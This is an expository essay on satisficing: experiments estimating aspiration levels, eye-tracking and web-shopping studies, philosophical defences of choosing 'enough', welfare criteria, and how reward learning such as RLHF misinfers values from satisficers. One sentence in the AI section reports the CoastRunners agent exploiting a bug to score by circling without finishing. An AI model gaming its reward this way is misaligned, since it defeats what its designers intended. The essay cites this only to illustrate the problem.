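A final choice reveals a preference if the observer knows that either the chosen option or the rejected one is unsatisfactory. Caplin and Dean prove that a record is consistent with a satisficer who has perfect recall and a fixed aspiration level exactly when these comparisons and those from switches contain no cycle. On an ordinary day, when her level is 5, the woman reserves *a* and stops, so the observer has no switch to learn from.

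### Prizes written as sums

Caplin and colleagues collected data of this kind from undergraduates at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a sum, such as seven plus three minus two. The researchers knew which option was worth most, but the students had to work it out. Menus had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. The amounts averaged about $4 and could reach $35. Students saw a graph of their distribution beforehand. Each round began with a worthless option selected, and students could click on another at any time.

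There were four experiments:

- In the standard experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and only the final selection counted.
- In the choice process experiment, 76 students faced 1,066 menus. They had two minutes for each, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment.
- In the third experiment, 21 students faced 206 menus of 20 options that mixed easy and hard sums, with the same payment rule.
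- In the fourth, 29 students faced 407 menus under the standard rules, but with a two-minute limit.

Paying students for the option they have selected at a random moment gives them a reason to keep their current favourite selected. A student who has found $12 but still has $5 selected earns $7 less if the computer picks that moment. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 students said they had always kept their preferred option selected.

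In the standard experiment, students missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round. The table gives results by type of menu. The last two columns come from the choice process experiment.

| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best, standard | Missed the best, choice process | Estimated aspiration level | Decisions that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 | 90% |
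| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 | 78% |

Caplin and colleagues first tested whether students searched item by item. Someone who works out each sum correctly before moving to the next should switch only to larger amounts. For almost 70% of students, more than 90% of their recorded choices fitted this rule. The researchers also compared each student with 1,000 simulated people who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 students followed the rule more closely than at least 95% of those simulations.

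The number of options made little difference to this result. About 95% of the record fitted the rule when the sums were easy, and about 84% when they were hard. In the hardest menus, students' switches were therefore still a fairly good guide to which of two options they preferred, even though their final choices often weren't what they would have liked best.

### Estimating the level from decisions to stop

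If a student switches to another option after selecting one, they went on searching. If there was no later switch, Caplin and colleagues counted the student as having stopped only if the student pressed the submit button and the selected option wasn't the best on the menu. A student who already has the best option can't switch to a better one, so they may have kept looking without switching.

They assumed that all students facing the same type of menu had the same aspiration level t, plus a random disturbance ε that changed with every decision. A student who has selected an option worth v stops if

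v ≥ t + ε.

If ε follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1, the probability of stopping is Φ(v − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A student with a level of $10 would stop 16% of the time at $9, half the time at $10, and 84% at $11. The estimated level is the value of t that makes the observed decisions most likely.

The estimated levels fall when the sums get harder, as one would expect if each further sum takes more effort. They also rise with the size of the menu, which is more surprising because the students knew the distribution of prizes. In Caplin and colleagues' model of costly search, the best level doesn't depend on the number of options. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a habit from everyday life, where people search large menus for longer to find out what is available.

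With these levels, the model fits between 78% and 90% of decisions, compared with the 50% it would fit if people stopped or continued at random. It fits some students much better than others. Six of the 68 students whose switches looked sequential followed it less than half the time, but leaving them out hardly changes the estimates.

The estimates may be too low, because the record includes only the options that students selected. If a student selects $12, works through five more sums and gives up after finding nothing better, the model counts the search as having stopped at $12 and treats that amount as good enough, even though the student was still looking.

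### Two kinds of noise

Suppose the same model describes the woman, with an aspiration level of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. When she views a flat, she accepts d half the time, a 84% of the time, b about 2% of the time, and c almost always. Caplin and colleagues point out that she may judge every flat correctly but have only a rough idea of her aspiration level, or she may know her level exactly but misjudge the flats. The condition v ≥ t + ε is the same as v − ε ≥ t, so her decisions to stop or go on can't show which is true.

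An observer who wants to learn a flat-hunter's preferences needs to know whether only her aspiration level is unsteady or she also misjudges flats. If only her level is unsteady, every switch she makes still reveals a true preference. If she misjudges flats, she will sometimes give up a better one for a worse one.

Switches therefore provide some evidence about the source of the noise. In the choice process experiment, about 10% of rounds included a switch to a smaller amount, so students must have misjudged some options. The stopping model also fits worse when the sums are hard, perhaps because students misjudge more options or because they are less sure of their standards. A model with a single aspiration level for all students will treat differences between them as noise, for example if one always stops at $8 and another at $12.

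### Rival explanations

Errors in arithmetic can't explain the results on their own, though students could have made some errors and also stopped early. Caplin and colleagues simulated people who looked at every option but got some sums wrong. For each type of menu, they estimated how large the errors would have to be to best predict students' choices. With 40 easy sums, the standard deviation was about $3.50, when the average option was worth only about $4. Simulated people who made errors of the estimated size still did better than the real students. With 40 hard sums, they missed the best option 44% of the time and lost $2.48 on average, whereas the students missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. The simulated people also switched to worse options more often than the students did.

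Students who found a large amount with their first selection stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer. If they had all searched for a fixed time and then taken the best option they had found, they would have stopped at about the same time.

The two-minute limit explains about six of the ten percentage points separating error rates in the standard and choice process experiments. Averaged over the six types of menu, students missed the best option 33.7% of the time with no limit, 39.5% with the limit, and 43.6% in the choice process experiment. Caplin and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the payment rule, since an option found late in the round is less likely to be selected at the moment that counts. Estimated aspiration levels were also lower in the choice process experiment for four of the six types of menu, so collecting provisional choices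 in this way seems to change how people search.

A student who fully accounted for the payment rule would have lowered their aspiration level as the round went on. The researchers tested for this by comparing options that students accepted with options that they passed over. If the aspiration level is fixed, the accepted option should be worth more, regardless of when the two decisions were made. If it falls over time, this must hold only when the student accepted one option earlier in a round than they passed over the other. Students' decisions contradicted the fixed-level prediction in 24% of the comparisons it covers and the falling-level prediction in 32% of those it covers, so there was little sign that their aspiration levels fell.

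### The order in which people searched

The experiments also give some evidence on full support, the assumption that any option might be examined first. In the choice process experiment, 53% of students tended to work down the screen. These students were less likely to find the best option when it was lower on the screen. Position had a smaller effect on the other students, which wasn't statistically significant. In the experiment that mixed easy and hard sums, 17 of the 21 students searched from top to bottom, from easy to hard, or both. An option with a complicated description near the bottom of a long list may therefore have almost no chance of being seen first.

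Someone who reads downwards may not have considered everything higher up. If a student who works down the screen considers each option and selects the tenth, it should be worth more than the nine above it. These students' selections passed this test about 92% of the time with easy sums but only about 58% of the time with hard ones, so with hard sums they may have skipped some options or not worked them out fully.

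### Eye tracking

Eye trackers can record options that people look at but don't choose. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, had 41 hungry students at Caltech rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then chose from 75 menus of 4, 9 or 16 snacks. They had three seconds for each choice and risked a $3 penalty for taking longer. At the end, they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly drawn round.

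If the students had been satisficing, the chance that they stopped after looking at a snack should have been near zero for low ratings and jumped to 100% at the aspiration level. Instead it rose gradually with the rating and never exceeded 50%. This was true even in the first two seconds, when they still had time to look further. Reutskaja and colleagues found that a hybrid rule fitted better, in which people become more likely to stop as time passes and as the best snack they have seen gets better.

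Differences between students might explain the gradual rise, because students with sharp but different aspiration levels would together produce a smooth curve. Those differences less easily explain why the curve never passes 50%. Nearly everyone should stop on seeing a snack with the top rating, unless about half the students had standards that no snack could meet.

The tasks in the two studies were very different, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Caplin and colleagues. Looking at a snack takes about a third of a second and working out a sum takes much longer, so students choosing snacks had less reason to stop early. The studies also define stopping differently. Suppose a student sees a favourite snack, glances at two others, and goes back to the favourite. The eye tracker records that the student kept searching, but choice process data would show that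 the student made one selection and stopped.

In both experiments, people usually chose the best of what they had seen but often missed better options. In rounds with 16 snacks, students looked at 5.5 on average and saw the best one 43% of the time. They chose the best snack they had seen in 69% of all 16-snack rounds, whereas picking at random from those they had seen would have done so in 18%.

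On a menu of nine snacks, students were almost 60% more likely to choose the one in the centre than similar snacks elsewhere. Their choices achieved 91% of the possible gain over an average snack when their favourite snacks were in the places they looked most often, but only 30% when their least-liked snacks were there. What students looked at had little to do with what they liked, so a snack's position could easily decide whether they chose it.

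Lu and Hutchinson (2017) also used eye tracking to compare rules for stopping. A fixed threshold fitted their data less well than a model in which the value of searching changes during the search. This model predicted that how long shoppers searched would depend on whether a page listed their favourite products first or last, and a follow-up experiment with real incentives confirmed the prediction.

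### Buying books online

De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, studied more than 15,000 purchases from online bookshops in 2002 and 2004, using a research company's browsing records for large panels of internet users. They compared two models of how people shop. In the first, people search one shop at a time. In the second, they decide in advance how many shops to visit and then buy from the best of them.

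Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, predicts that a satisficer will buy from the last shop they visited, unless they have already visited every available shop. They should also be more likely to stop searching if they have found a good offer.

Neither prediction fitted the data well. De los Santos and colleagues found that 24% of buyers had visited more than one shop in the seven days before a purchase. Of these, 35% went back to an earlier shop to buy, and 45% of those who went back hadn't yet visited every shop they were known to have used before. Prices also seemed to have no effect on whether people kept searching. The first shop was at least as cheap as the other in 64% of purchases where the buyer visited one shop, and in 62% where the buyer visited two. De los Santos and colleagues concluded that buyers behaved more as if they had decided in advance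 how many shops to visit.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Buyers who went back while they still had familiar shops left to try made only about 4% of all purchases (the product of the three percentages). The 76% who visited a single shop could have been following either rule, since they might have decided beforehand to visit only one or might have been satisficers who found the first price good enough. If most buyers accept any ordinary price from a shop they trust, a difference of a few dollars won't affect whether they keep looking.

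De los Santos and colleagues also didn't know most of the prices that people saw. The records included only the price a buyer paid, so the researchers filled in prices at other shops from the most recent purchase of the same book there, which was almost 11 days away on average. They could do this for more than one shop in only 13% of cases. They found no effect of price even when the two main shops' prices differed by more than 25%, or when they compared a book's price with its usual price at the same shop. Dean nevertheless cautions that the data have little statistical power.

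Buyers who went back to an earlier shop didn't follow the simplest rule, in which the aspiration level is fixed. But De los Santos and colleagues acknowledge that people might also go back if searching becomes more costly as they go on, or if they learn about prices along the way. A shopper who expected to find something cheaper and didn't might lower her aspiration level and accept an offer she had passed over.

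### Aspiration levels that people state

Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017) took a more direct approach in *When and how to satisfice* by having people state their aspiration levels. In their experiment, 48 people each faced 100 problems in which the computer held several hidden payoffs between 1 and 100. They could take the lowest payoff for free or pay a fee to get the highest. They could also name an aspiration level and pay a different fee to learn whether any payoff reached it. If one did, they could take the lowest payoff that reached it or try another level.

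Suppose the payoffs are 9, 18, 19, 55 and 75, and it costs 10 to find the highest one and 1 each time to ask about a level. Someone who takes the free payoff gets 9. Someone who pays to find the highest gets 75 − 10 = 65. Someone who asks about 40, then about 70, and then stops gets 75 − 2 = 73.

The experiment tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people don't know how likely each payoff is and try to limit regret, meaning the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. The theory predicts which of the three strategies people will use at given fees. It also predicts that each level they name will be halfway between the lowest and highest values the top payoff could still have.

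Hey and colleagues found that people chose the predicted strategy in 56% of problems. They took the free payoff half the time, although this was the theory's strategy in only 17.5% of problems. When the theory's strategy was to pay for the highest payoff, people did so less than 10% of the time. When it was to satisfice, they went through the predicted number of rounds in only 14% of problems. People earned more on average than they would have by following the theory, so these departures weren't necessarily mistakes.

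The levels people named were closer to the prediction. On average they were about 0.44 times the lower limit plus 0.58 times the upper limit, whereas the theory gives 0.5 for each. In the first round, with limits of 1 and 100, this means a level of about 59 instead of 50.5. People can evidently state an aspiration level and revise it sensibly as they learn more. But because the computer did the searching, the experiment doesn't show that people stop at the first satisfactory option when they examine the options themselves.

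### Estimating the level and tastes together

In most practical settings, researchers have to estimate both what an option is worth to a person and the person's aspiration level. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, did this with an experiment that recorded what people looked at and what they chose. In their model, a product is satisfactory only if it is acceptable on every attribute. The results strongly supported the satisficing rule for when people stop searching, and the model predicted choices held out from the fitting better than a standard maximising model did.

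They also found that people's opinions of the products influenced where they looked next, whereas Reutskaja and colleagues found that students looked at snacks almost regardless of how much they liked them. If people tend to look sooner at things they like, their search order depends on their tastes, which causes the same difficulty for an observer as personalised search results.

Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, developed a model that researchers can apply to ordinary survey data. The probability that option j is satisfactory is

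s(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − v(j))),

where v(j) is its estimated value and t is the aspiration level. The chooser takes option j if it is satisfactory and every earlier option was not, so its probability is s(j) multiplied by 1 − s(i) for each earlier option i. If nothing is satisfactory, a fallback rule applies.

With the woman's values and an aspiration level of 5, the model predicts that she takes flat a 73% of the time and flat c 23% if she views the flats from a to d. If she views them in reverse, she takes flat d 50% of the time and flat c 49%. A researcher who assumes the wrong order will therefore get her tastes wrong.

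Sandorf and colleagues tested the model with a survey about wine in Britain. Three groups, with 1,613 people in all, saw three, six or nine bottles at once. A fourth group of 424 people could reveal up to nine bottles one at a time by clicking a button. Everyone could also choose to buy nothing.

For the three groups that saw all the bottles at once, the researchers assumed that people read from left to right. With nine bottles, adding an aspiration level to a model of maximising improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, by 186 units. But people chose bottles on the left more often, which the maximising model could not account for. Once the researchers added a separate term for each position, adding an aspiration level improved the log-likelihood by only 0.002 units, so the apparent evidence for satisficing was just a tendency to choose from the left.

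In the fourth group, where the order was known, adding an aspiration level improved the log-likelihood by 27 units even with the position terms included. In almost 60% of their choices, these people took the last option they had revealed when they could have revealed more, as a satisficer would. But in about half of these cases they had declined to buy without revealing any bottles. They may have been content with what they had, or uninterested in the survey.

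Good fit is a weak test of whether people maximise, because a maximising model can predict satisficers' choices nearly as well as the correct model does. Sandorf and colleagues simulated people who satisficed and maximised only if nothing was satisfactory. Compared with a maximising model, their satisficing model improved the share of correct predictions by at most 1.8% with two options and 7.6% with 50.

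The estimated aspiration level also has to be interpreted with care. The model includes one random term for the value of an option and another for the aspiration level, but only the difference between them affects choices, so the two kinds of noise again can't be separated. Raising the aspiration level by one has much the same effect as lowering the value of every bottle by one, so someone who keeps rejecting bottles may have high standards or may just not like wine very much.

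### Which records to collect

When options come one at a time, the most useful data to add to final choices is a record of the search order, such as the agent's diary of viewings. The record also shows whether the woman kept searching after finding a flat she could have accepted, which may not be clear from provisional choices alone.

Even without the diary, the observer can use provisional choices to compare flats, provided that the searcher updates her reservation whenever she finds a better one. To give her a reason to do so, the agent might have to adopt something like Caplin and colleagues' payment rule, which could itself lead her to stop searching sooner.

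Timing helps distinguish people who stopped because they were satisfied from those who ran out of time. If the woman signs for d five minutes before the office closes, she may never have thought it good enough. Reutskaja and colleagues excluded the last second of each round from their test of satisficing for a similar reason.

Asking the woman for her aspiration level before each viewing could help separate the two kinds of noise. If she gives the same answer every time but accepts flat d on only half of her visits, she is probably misjudging the flat. If her answers vary and she accepts d whenever her stated level is 5 or less, her level is changing. This works only if her answers are accurate and being asked doesn't change what she will accept.

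## Whether an aspiration level is an error, a saving of effort or a preference

Suppose an observer has the agent's diary, knows that the woman's aspiration level is 5, and even knows that flat c is worth 9 to her. She has just signed for a. It still isn't clear whether anything went wrong, because she could have a level of 5 for at least three reasons:

- Error: she would rather have had c, and she stopped too soon to get it.
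- Saving of effort: another viewing would have cost her more than she could expect to gain from it.
- Preference: she wanted a flat that was good enough, and had no wish for a better one.

A person who takes the first acceptable option behaves the same way whether her aspiration level is an error, a saving of effort or a preference, but the help she needs differs. If she made an error, she needs higher standards or better information. If she was saving effort, she needs viewings that take less effort. If she only wanted an option that was good enough, she doesn't need help.

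### The best level when looking is costly

Whether a level of 5 is too low depends on what a viewing costs. Suppose she has found a flat worth v and can view another at a cost of k, measured on the same scale. She can always go back to the first flat, so a worse one does no harm, and one worth z adds z − v if z is higher. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

∫ (z − v) dF(z), over all z above v,

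where F is the distribution of values. This gain shrinks as v rises. The best aspiration level, R, is the value of v at which the gain equals k. Caplin and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for someone who knows the distribution and pays the same cost for every look.

She only has to consider the next look when deciding whether to continue. If the best flat she has found is below R, one more look is worth its cost, so she should continue however few flats are left. If it is above R, the next look isn't worth its cost, and finding a better flat would make further looks even less worthwhile, so she should stop however many are left. The best aspiration level is therefore the same for 10 flats as for 40.

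Caplin and colleagues drew the values of their sums from an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, cut off at $35. Without the cutoff, which makes little difference, the chance that a new option is worth more than v is e^(−v/4), and options that beat v do so by 4 on average, whatever v is. The expected gain is therefore 4e^(−v/4). If a look costs 0.4,

4e^(−R/4) = 0.4, so R = 4 ln 10 ≈ 9.2.

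If the woman expects flats to follow this distribution and each viewing lowers her payoff by 0.4, she should not stop at a, because she can expect to gain about 0.9 from the next viewing. She should even pass over c, which is just below the value at which she should stop, look at d, and then go back to c.

A level of 5 would be best if a viewing cost about 1.15, but at a cost of 0.4 it is an error. With an unlimited supply of flats, someone with a level of 5 views 3.5 flats on average and takes one worth 9, which leaves 7.6 after costs. Someone with a level of 9.2 views ten and takes one worth 13.2, which leaves 9.2. The error might also lie in her beliefs about the flats. If she thought the average flat was worth only 2, she would calculate a best level of 3.2, and an adviser could help just by telling her what was on the market.

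The students' levels don't entirely fit the idea that they were saving effort. With easy sums and no time limit, Caplin and colleagues estimated a level of $10.05 for 10 options and $16.38 for 40. If both levels were optimal, working out a sum cost the students about 32 cents in small menus and less than 7 cents in large ones, although the sums were equally hard. More likely, they stopped too soon in small menus or searched too long in large ones. Caplin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people search for more information in large menus because they feel more regret when choosing from them. If so, some of the students' extra searching may have been worthwhile because it spared them regret.

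The students' lower levels for harder sums fit better, because the best level falls as the cost of a look rises, from 9.2 to 6.4 if the cost doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Permana (*Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion*, 2019) reanalysed Hey and colleagues' experiment and found that the levels people named were closer to those that maximise expected utility than to those Manski's theory predicts. But Permana's model fits the data more easily because it has a parameter for each person's attitude to risk, and it implies that people sought risk when they set their levels.

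Someone may have the best aspiration level without having weighed the costs of search. *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) points out that a satisficer stops because she thinks her option is good enough, while an optimiser who allows for search costs stops because she thinks further search isn't worth it. They may stop at the same point, but only the optimiser needs to estimate her chance of finding something better. Making flats easier to view would be one way to tell them apart, because the optimiser would become more demanding but someone with a fixed idea of a good enough flat would not.

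### Inferring what a look costs

To tell an error from a saving of effort, the observer needs to know the woman's search cost for each viewing. Researchers often estimate search costs from how much people search, assuming that a look reveals an option's full value. Sato and Shirakawa (2024, revised November 2026) drop this assumption in *Feasible Search Behavior*. In their model, a look may reveal only part of the value, as when someone views a flat after dark, and the observer doesn't know how much. They find that if all options have the same search cost and the same prospects, a record of how often people look puts an upper limit on the cost but no lower limit.

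For example, suppose there are two flats, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and someone always views one of them and views the other 80% of the time. By Sato and Shirakawa's formula, the probability of a second viewing is at most 5/(5 + k), so k, the effort of a viewing, is at most 1.25. If viewings took more effort than that, she would make them only if they revealed good flats fairly often, and then she would stop after the first one more than 20% of the time. But k could also be close to zero, because someone who finds viewings almost effortless may still skip the second if she expects to learn almost nothing from it.

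Stopping early is therefore not good evidence that looking took much effort, and searching a lot doesn't show that the search was worthwhile. Sato and Shirakawa prove that every pattern of search their model allows could come from people who, once the effort of viewing is subtracted, do no better on average than if viewings had revealed nothing. Their model also assumes that people search in the best way given what they can learn, so it can't be used to detect errors.

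### Turning down something better

If the woman was making an error or saving effort, she would presumably have been glad to get c for nothing. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that some people would not be, and that they need not be irrational. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, gives several examples:

- An office worker who isn't hungry would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator beside the desk, but doesn't take one.
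- A character in a fairy tale can wish for any amount of money and asks for enough to live comfortably.
- A house seller receives a satisfactory offer from a buyer who doesn't expect an answer for several days. The agent suggests waiting in case someone offers more. Waiting carries no risk, but the seller accepts at once.

Slote asks us to assume that these people simply have enough and are not acting on a hidden motive. The office worker isn't on a diet, and the character in the fairy tale isn't afraid that wealth corrupts.

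Slote gives two reasons people might have for such choices. One is that the better option would give them much more than they need. For example, many people offered one or two free copies of the same newspaper would take one, even if the second were no trouble to carry. The other is that they are fine as they are, like a hotel guest who keeps his newspaper when a nervous employee offers to swap it for an identical copy.

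One might object that the office worker refuses the snack because it wouldn't be good for him just then. Slote replies that what people want can differ from what is good for them. We accept this when people sacrifice their own interests for others, so we can't assume that something wouldn't benefit a person just because he turns it down.

Philip Pettit raised a more difficult objection. He granted that the character in the fairy tale has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is enough, but saw no reason to choose it over great wealth. Slote answers that not needing more is such a reason. A critic could reply that lack of need only breaks ties, as with the newspapers, where a second copy would make nobody better or worse off. Slote finds it implausible that lack of need could be a reason but never outweigh even a small benefit. But the newspaper examples don't show that it can outweigh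 a benefit, because nobody in them gives one up. To show this, Slote relies on readers finding the choices in the snack and fairy tale examples reasonable.

Slote also considers whether these people are weak-willed, since they seem to act against their own judgement of what is best. He argues that they judge only that another outcome would be better for them, not that choosing it would be the better thing to do.

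Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, doubts that Slote's examples are satisficing in the strict sense. Slote's moderate person has a reason to take the better option, but it is outweighed by a competing reason, lack of need. Tucker compares this to accepting a worse result to respect someone's rights. A true satisficer aims at having enough for its own sake and needs no competing reason. Tucker suggests that this could be reasonable if, once an option is good enough, the extra value of a better one would justify choosing it but not require it. He argues that critics who rule this out assume their conclusion, but he also finds no good argument for satisficing and calls the result a kind of stalemate.

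Slote defends only the seller's choice not to hold out for more than $80,000. He doesn't think the seller should take $80,000 when another buyer has made a firm offer of $90,000, because the seller might one day need the extra $10,000. By the same reasoning, if the agent had offered the woman both a and c before she signed, she could have taken c and still been moderate. Signing for a without having seen c doesn't show that she would have turned c down.

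"Good enough" is also ambiguous. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes absolute from comparative satisficing and finds both in Slote's writings. Flat a meets the woman's absolute level of 5. But if her standard is instead comparative, such as a flat within 2 points of the best available, a isn't good enough while c is on the market, and she has missed her own standard without knowing it.

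### Maximising the chance of having enough

When outcomes are uncertain, it can be impossible to tell from people's choices whether they want as much as possible or just enough. Economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Castagnoli and Li Calzi showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996) that the same choices fit a person who maximises the probability of reaching an uncertain target.

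Suppose we scale utility to run from 0 to 1. It then rises as outcomes improve, just as the probability of reaching an uncertain target T does. We can therefore read the utility of an outcome x as the probability that x is good enough, U(x) = P(T ≤ x). If a gamble gives outcome x with probability p(x), and the target is independent of the gamble, then

Σ p(x) U(x) = Σ p(x) P(T ≤ x) = P(the outcome reaches T).

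For example, suppose the woman's utilities are 0 for flat b, 0.5 for d, 0.7 for a and 1 for c. She can have a for certain or toss a coin for b or c. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so she takes a. We could equally say that she isn't sure what she needs, and that a has a 70% chance of being enough, while c certainly is enough and b certainly isn't. The coin toss then gives her only a 50% chance of having enough.

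Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend this to cases where people have to judge the probabilities themselves. They show that if someone's choices satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, nobody can tell from those choices whether she is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. An adviser who sees the woman avoid the coin toss can't tell whether she values each further improvement less or is trying to make sure she has enough.

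This doesn't mean that maximisers are satisficers. Someone with an uncertain target still prefers c to a, because c is more likely to be enough. If she knew that the target was 5, then a, c and d would all be certain to reach it, so she would be indifferent between them and have no reason to refuse c. The equivalence can also fail if the target depends on what is on offer. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that people often raise their targets when they see a promising prospect.

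### Whether an adviser should look beyond the level

Suppose an adviser who knows the woman's full ranking could help her to get c. An argument for doing so might have four premises:

1. What is good for her is what she would prefer if she knew all the options.
2. If she knew all the options, she would prefer c to a.
3. She took a instead of c only because she saw a first.
4. The adviser can help her to get c without costing her more than c is worth to her.

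If these are all true, the adviser should consider how she ranks the flats above her aspiration level, instead of treating them all as equally good.

The first premise is a theory of welfare that philosophers and economists still debate. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends such theories against recent objections. The premise is easy to accept if she made an error or was saving effort, because then she would want c if she knew about it. But Slote's moderate person may know that something is good for her and still not want it. An adviser then has to decide whether to promote her good or respect her wishes.

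The second premise is true by definition if she made an error. If she was saving effort, it is likely but not certain, since she never compared the two flats and may not have had a settled view. If she only wanted a flat that was good enough, she might be indifferent between the two, or think c better but unnecessary. If her aspiration level is always 5, her choices can't show which of these three explanations is right.

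The third premise is true whether she made an error or was saving effort, and it may also be true if she only wanted a flat that was good enough. If she had seen c first, she would probably have taken it and been content. Being content with what she has gives her a reason to refuse c only once she has a. The adviser therefore needs to assume much less about her if he changes the order of the viewings than if he tries to talk her out of a flat she has already accepted.

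The fourth premise matters most if she is saving effort. Suppose the effort of each viewing offsets 1.15 of a flat's value, and the adviser persuades her to continue after a. She has to view b and then c, and the effort offsets 2.3 of the 3 she gains, so she ends up slightly better off. If c had been worth 8, she would have ended up worse off. But if the adviser arranges for her to see c first, she gets a flat worth 9 after one viewing. Someone who only wants a good enough flat would find being pressed to keep looking a nuisance in itself.

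The argument therefore gives the adviser a good reason to show her c first, but a much weaker reason to urge her to raise her standards.

### Judging welfare with and without a model

In practice the adviser doesn't know her full ranking and has to infer what is better for her from what she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that doesn't depend on any theory of why people choose as they do. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They show that any criterion that distinguishes between more options sometimes overrules people's choices.

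If the viewing order varies, the woman sometimes takes a and sometimes c when both are available, so the rule doesn't rank them. If the agent always shows the flats in alphabetical order, the rule ranks a above c, and an adviser would mistake a ranking produced by the agent's schedule for a fact about the woman's welfare.

Rubinstein and Salant give an example in which their approach, which models how choices depart from preferences, leads to the opposite conclusion from the model-free rule. Someone ranks four options twice, first as w, x, y, z and later as z, x, y, w. Under the model-free rule, this person prefers x to y, since x is above y both times. But if anyone who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything between them in the true ranking, only two true rankings fit both reports, and both put y above x: w, y, x, z and z, y, x, w.

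If the true ranking is w, y, x, z, the first report swaps the adjacent options x and y, and the second reverses the whole ranking. The person mistakenly ranks x above y both times. No true ranking with x above y fits the reports. For instance, if the person really preferred x to y and y to z, ranking z above x in the second report would require ranking y above x too, but that report has x above y.

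A defender of Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the example depends entirely on an unusual theory of mistakes. If the two rankings came from choices, they would also fit a satisficer with perfect recall who always looks at the options in the order w, x, y, z. If every option was good enough on the first occasion and only z on the second, the true ranking is z, x, y, w, which puts x above y. The two models fit the same data but disagree about whether x or y is better. An adviser who kept both models, as Rubinstein and Salant recommend, could not rank x and y, even though the person put x above y in both rankings. The example also assumes that the reports distort a hidden ranking. Bernheim describes the model-free approach as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, so it doesn't need a hidden ranking.

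Rubinstein and Salant reply that the model-free rule usually ranks few options, and fewer as data accumulate, because a single contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking. *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014) also argues for using models, but acknowledges that they raise their own problems. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule leaves some options unranked, and allow for refinements. For example, an adviser might ignore any choice the woman made before she had seen both a and c. But he would then need a record of what she saw, and would have to assume that choices made in ignorance don't count, which is already a simple model of how she chooses.

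Under both approaches, an adviser still has to decide what her aspiration level means. Rubinstein and Salant treat the level as distorting her choices without affecting her welfare. Suppose that on Monday she passes over a for c, and on Friday she sees both flats and keeps a because it is good enough. From the choices alone, an adviser using their satisficing model would conclude that c is better for her and assume that on Friday she stopped before seeing c. An adviser using Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave the two flats unranked. He would respect her decision on Friday but have no guidance about which flat to show her first.

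## What goes wrong when a machine learns values from satisficers

An adviser who infers what the woman likes from what she does could be a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build such programs partly because a machine's goals are hard to write down by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Most methods for learning goals from people's choices assume that people tend to choose what they like best, but a satisficer often doesn't.

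### Reward learning and the Boltzmann choice model

Reward learning means inferring the numerical goal, or reward function, that a behaviour serves. In its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person (the demonstrator) doing a task and looks for a reward function that would explain the person's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that learning a reward function is more useful than copying the person if the machine has to outperform people or work in new surroundings.

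Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

All these methods need an assumption about how choices depend on values. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of choosing option x is

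P(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)),

where r(x) is the reward from x, the sum runs over every option y on the menu, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best option. With β at 1 and the woman's true values, the model predicts that she takes flat c 93% of the time, a 5% and d 2%, and hardly ever takes b. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in RLHF.

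Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, review why the model is popular. It allows for mistakes, and a single parameter covers everything from random to perfect choice. It also has the highest entropy of any distribution that matches certain features of the observed behaviour, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond those features. Some researchers derive it from a theory in which people must use energy to find out which option is best. The model is also versatile. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to several kinds of feedback, treating each as a choice from a set of options.

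A program learns rewards by inverting the formula. If a person chooses x more often than y from the same menu, the program scores x higher by the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies, divided by β. The examples below set β to 1.

### Two misreadings

Suppose the woman's aspiration level is always 5, and the first satisfactory flat she sees is flat a 60% of the time, flat d 30% and flat c 10%. She then chooses the flats in those proportions. The learner scores flat a higher than flat c by ln 6, about 1.8, and flat d higher than flat c by ln 3, about 1.1. It ranks the flats a, d, c, b, but her own ranking is c, a, d, b.

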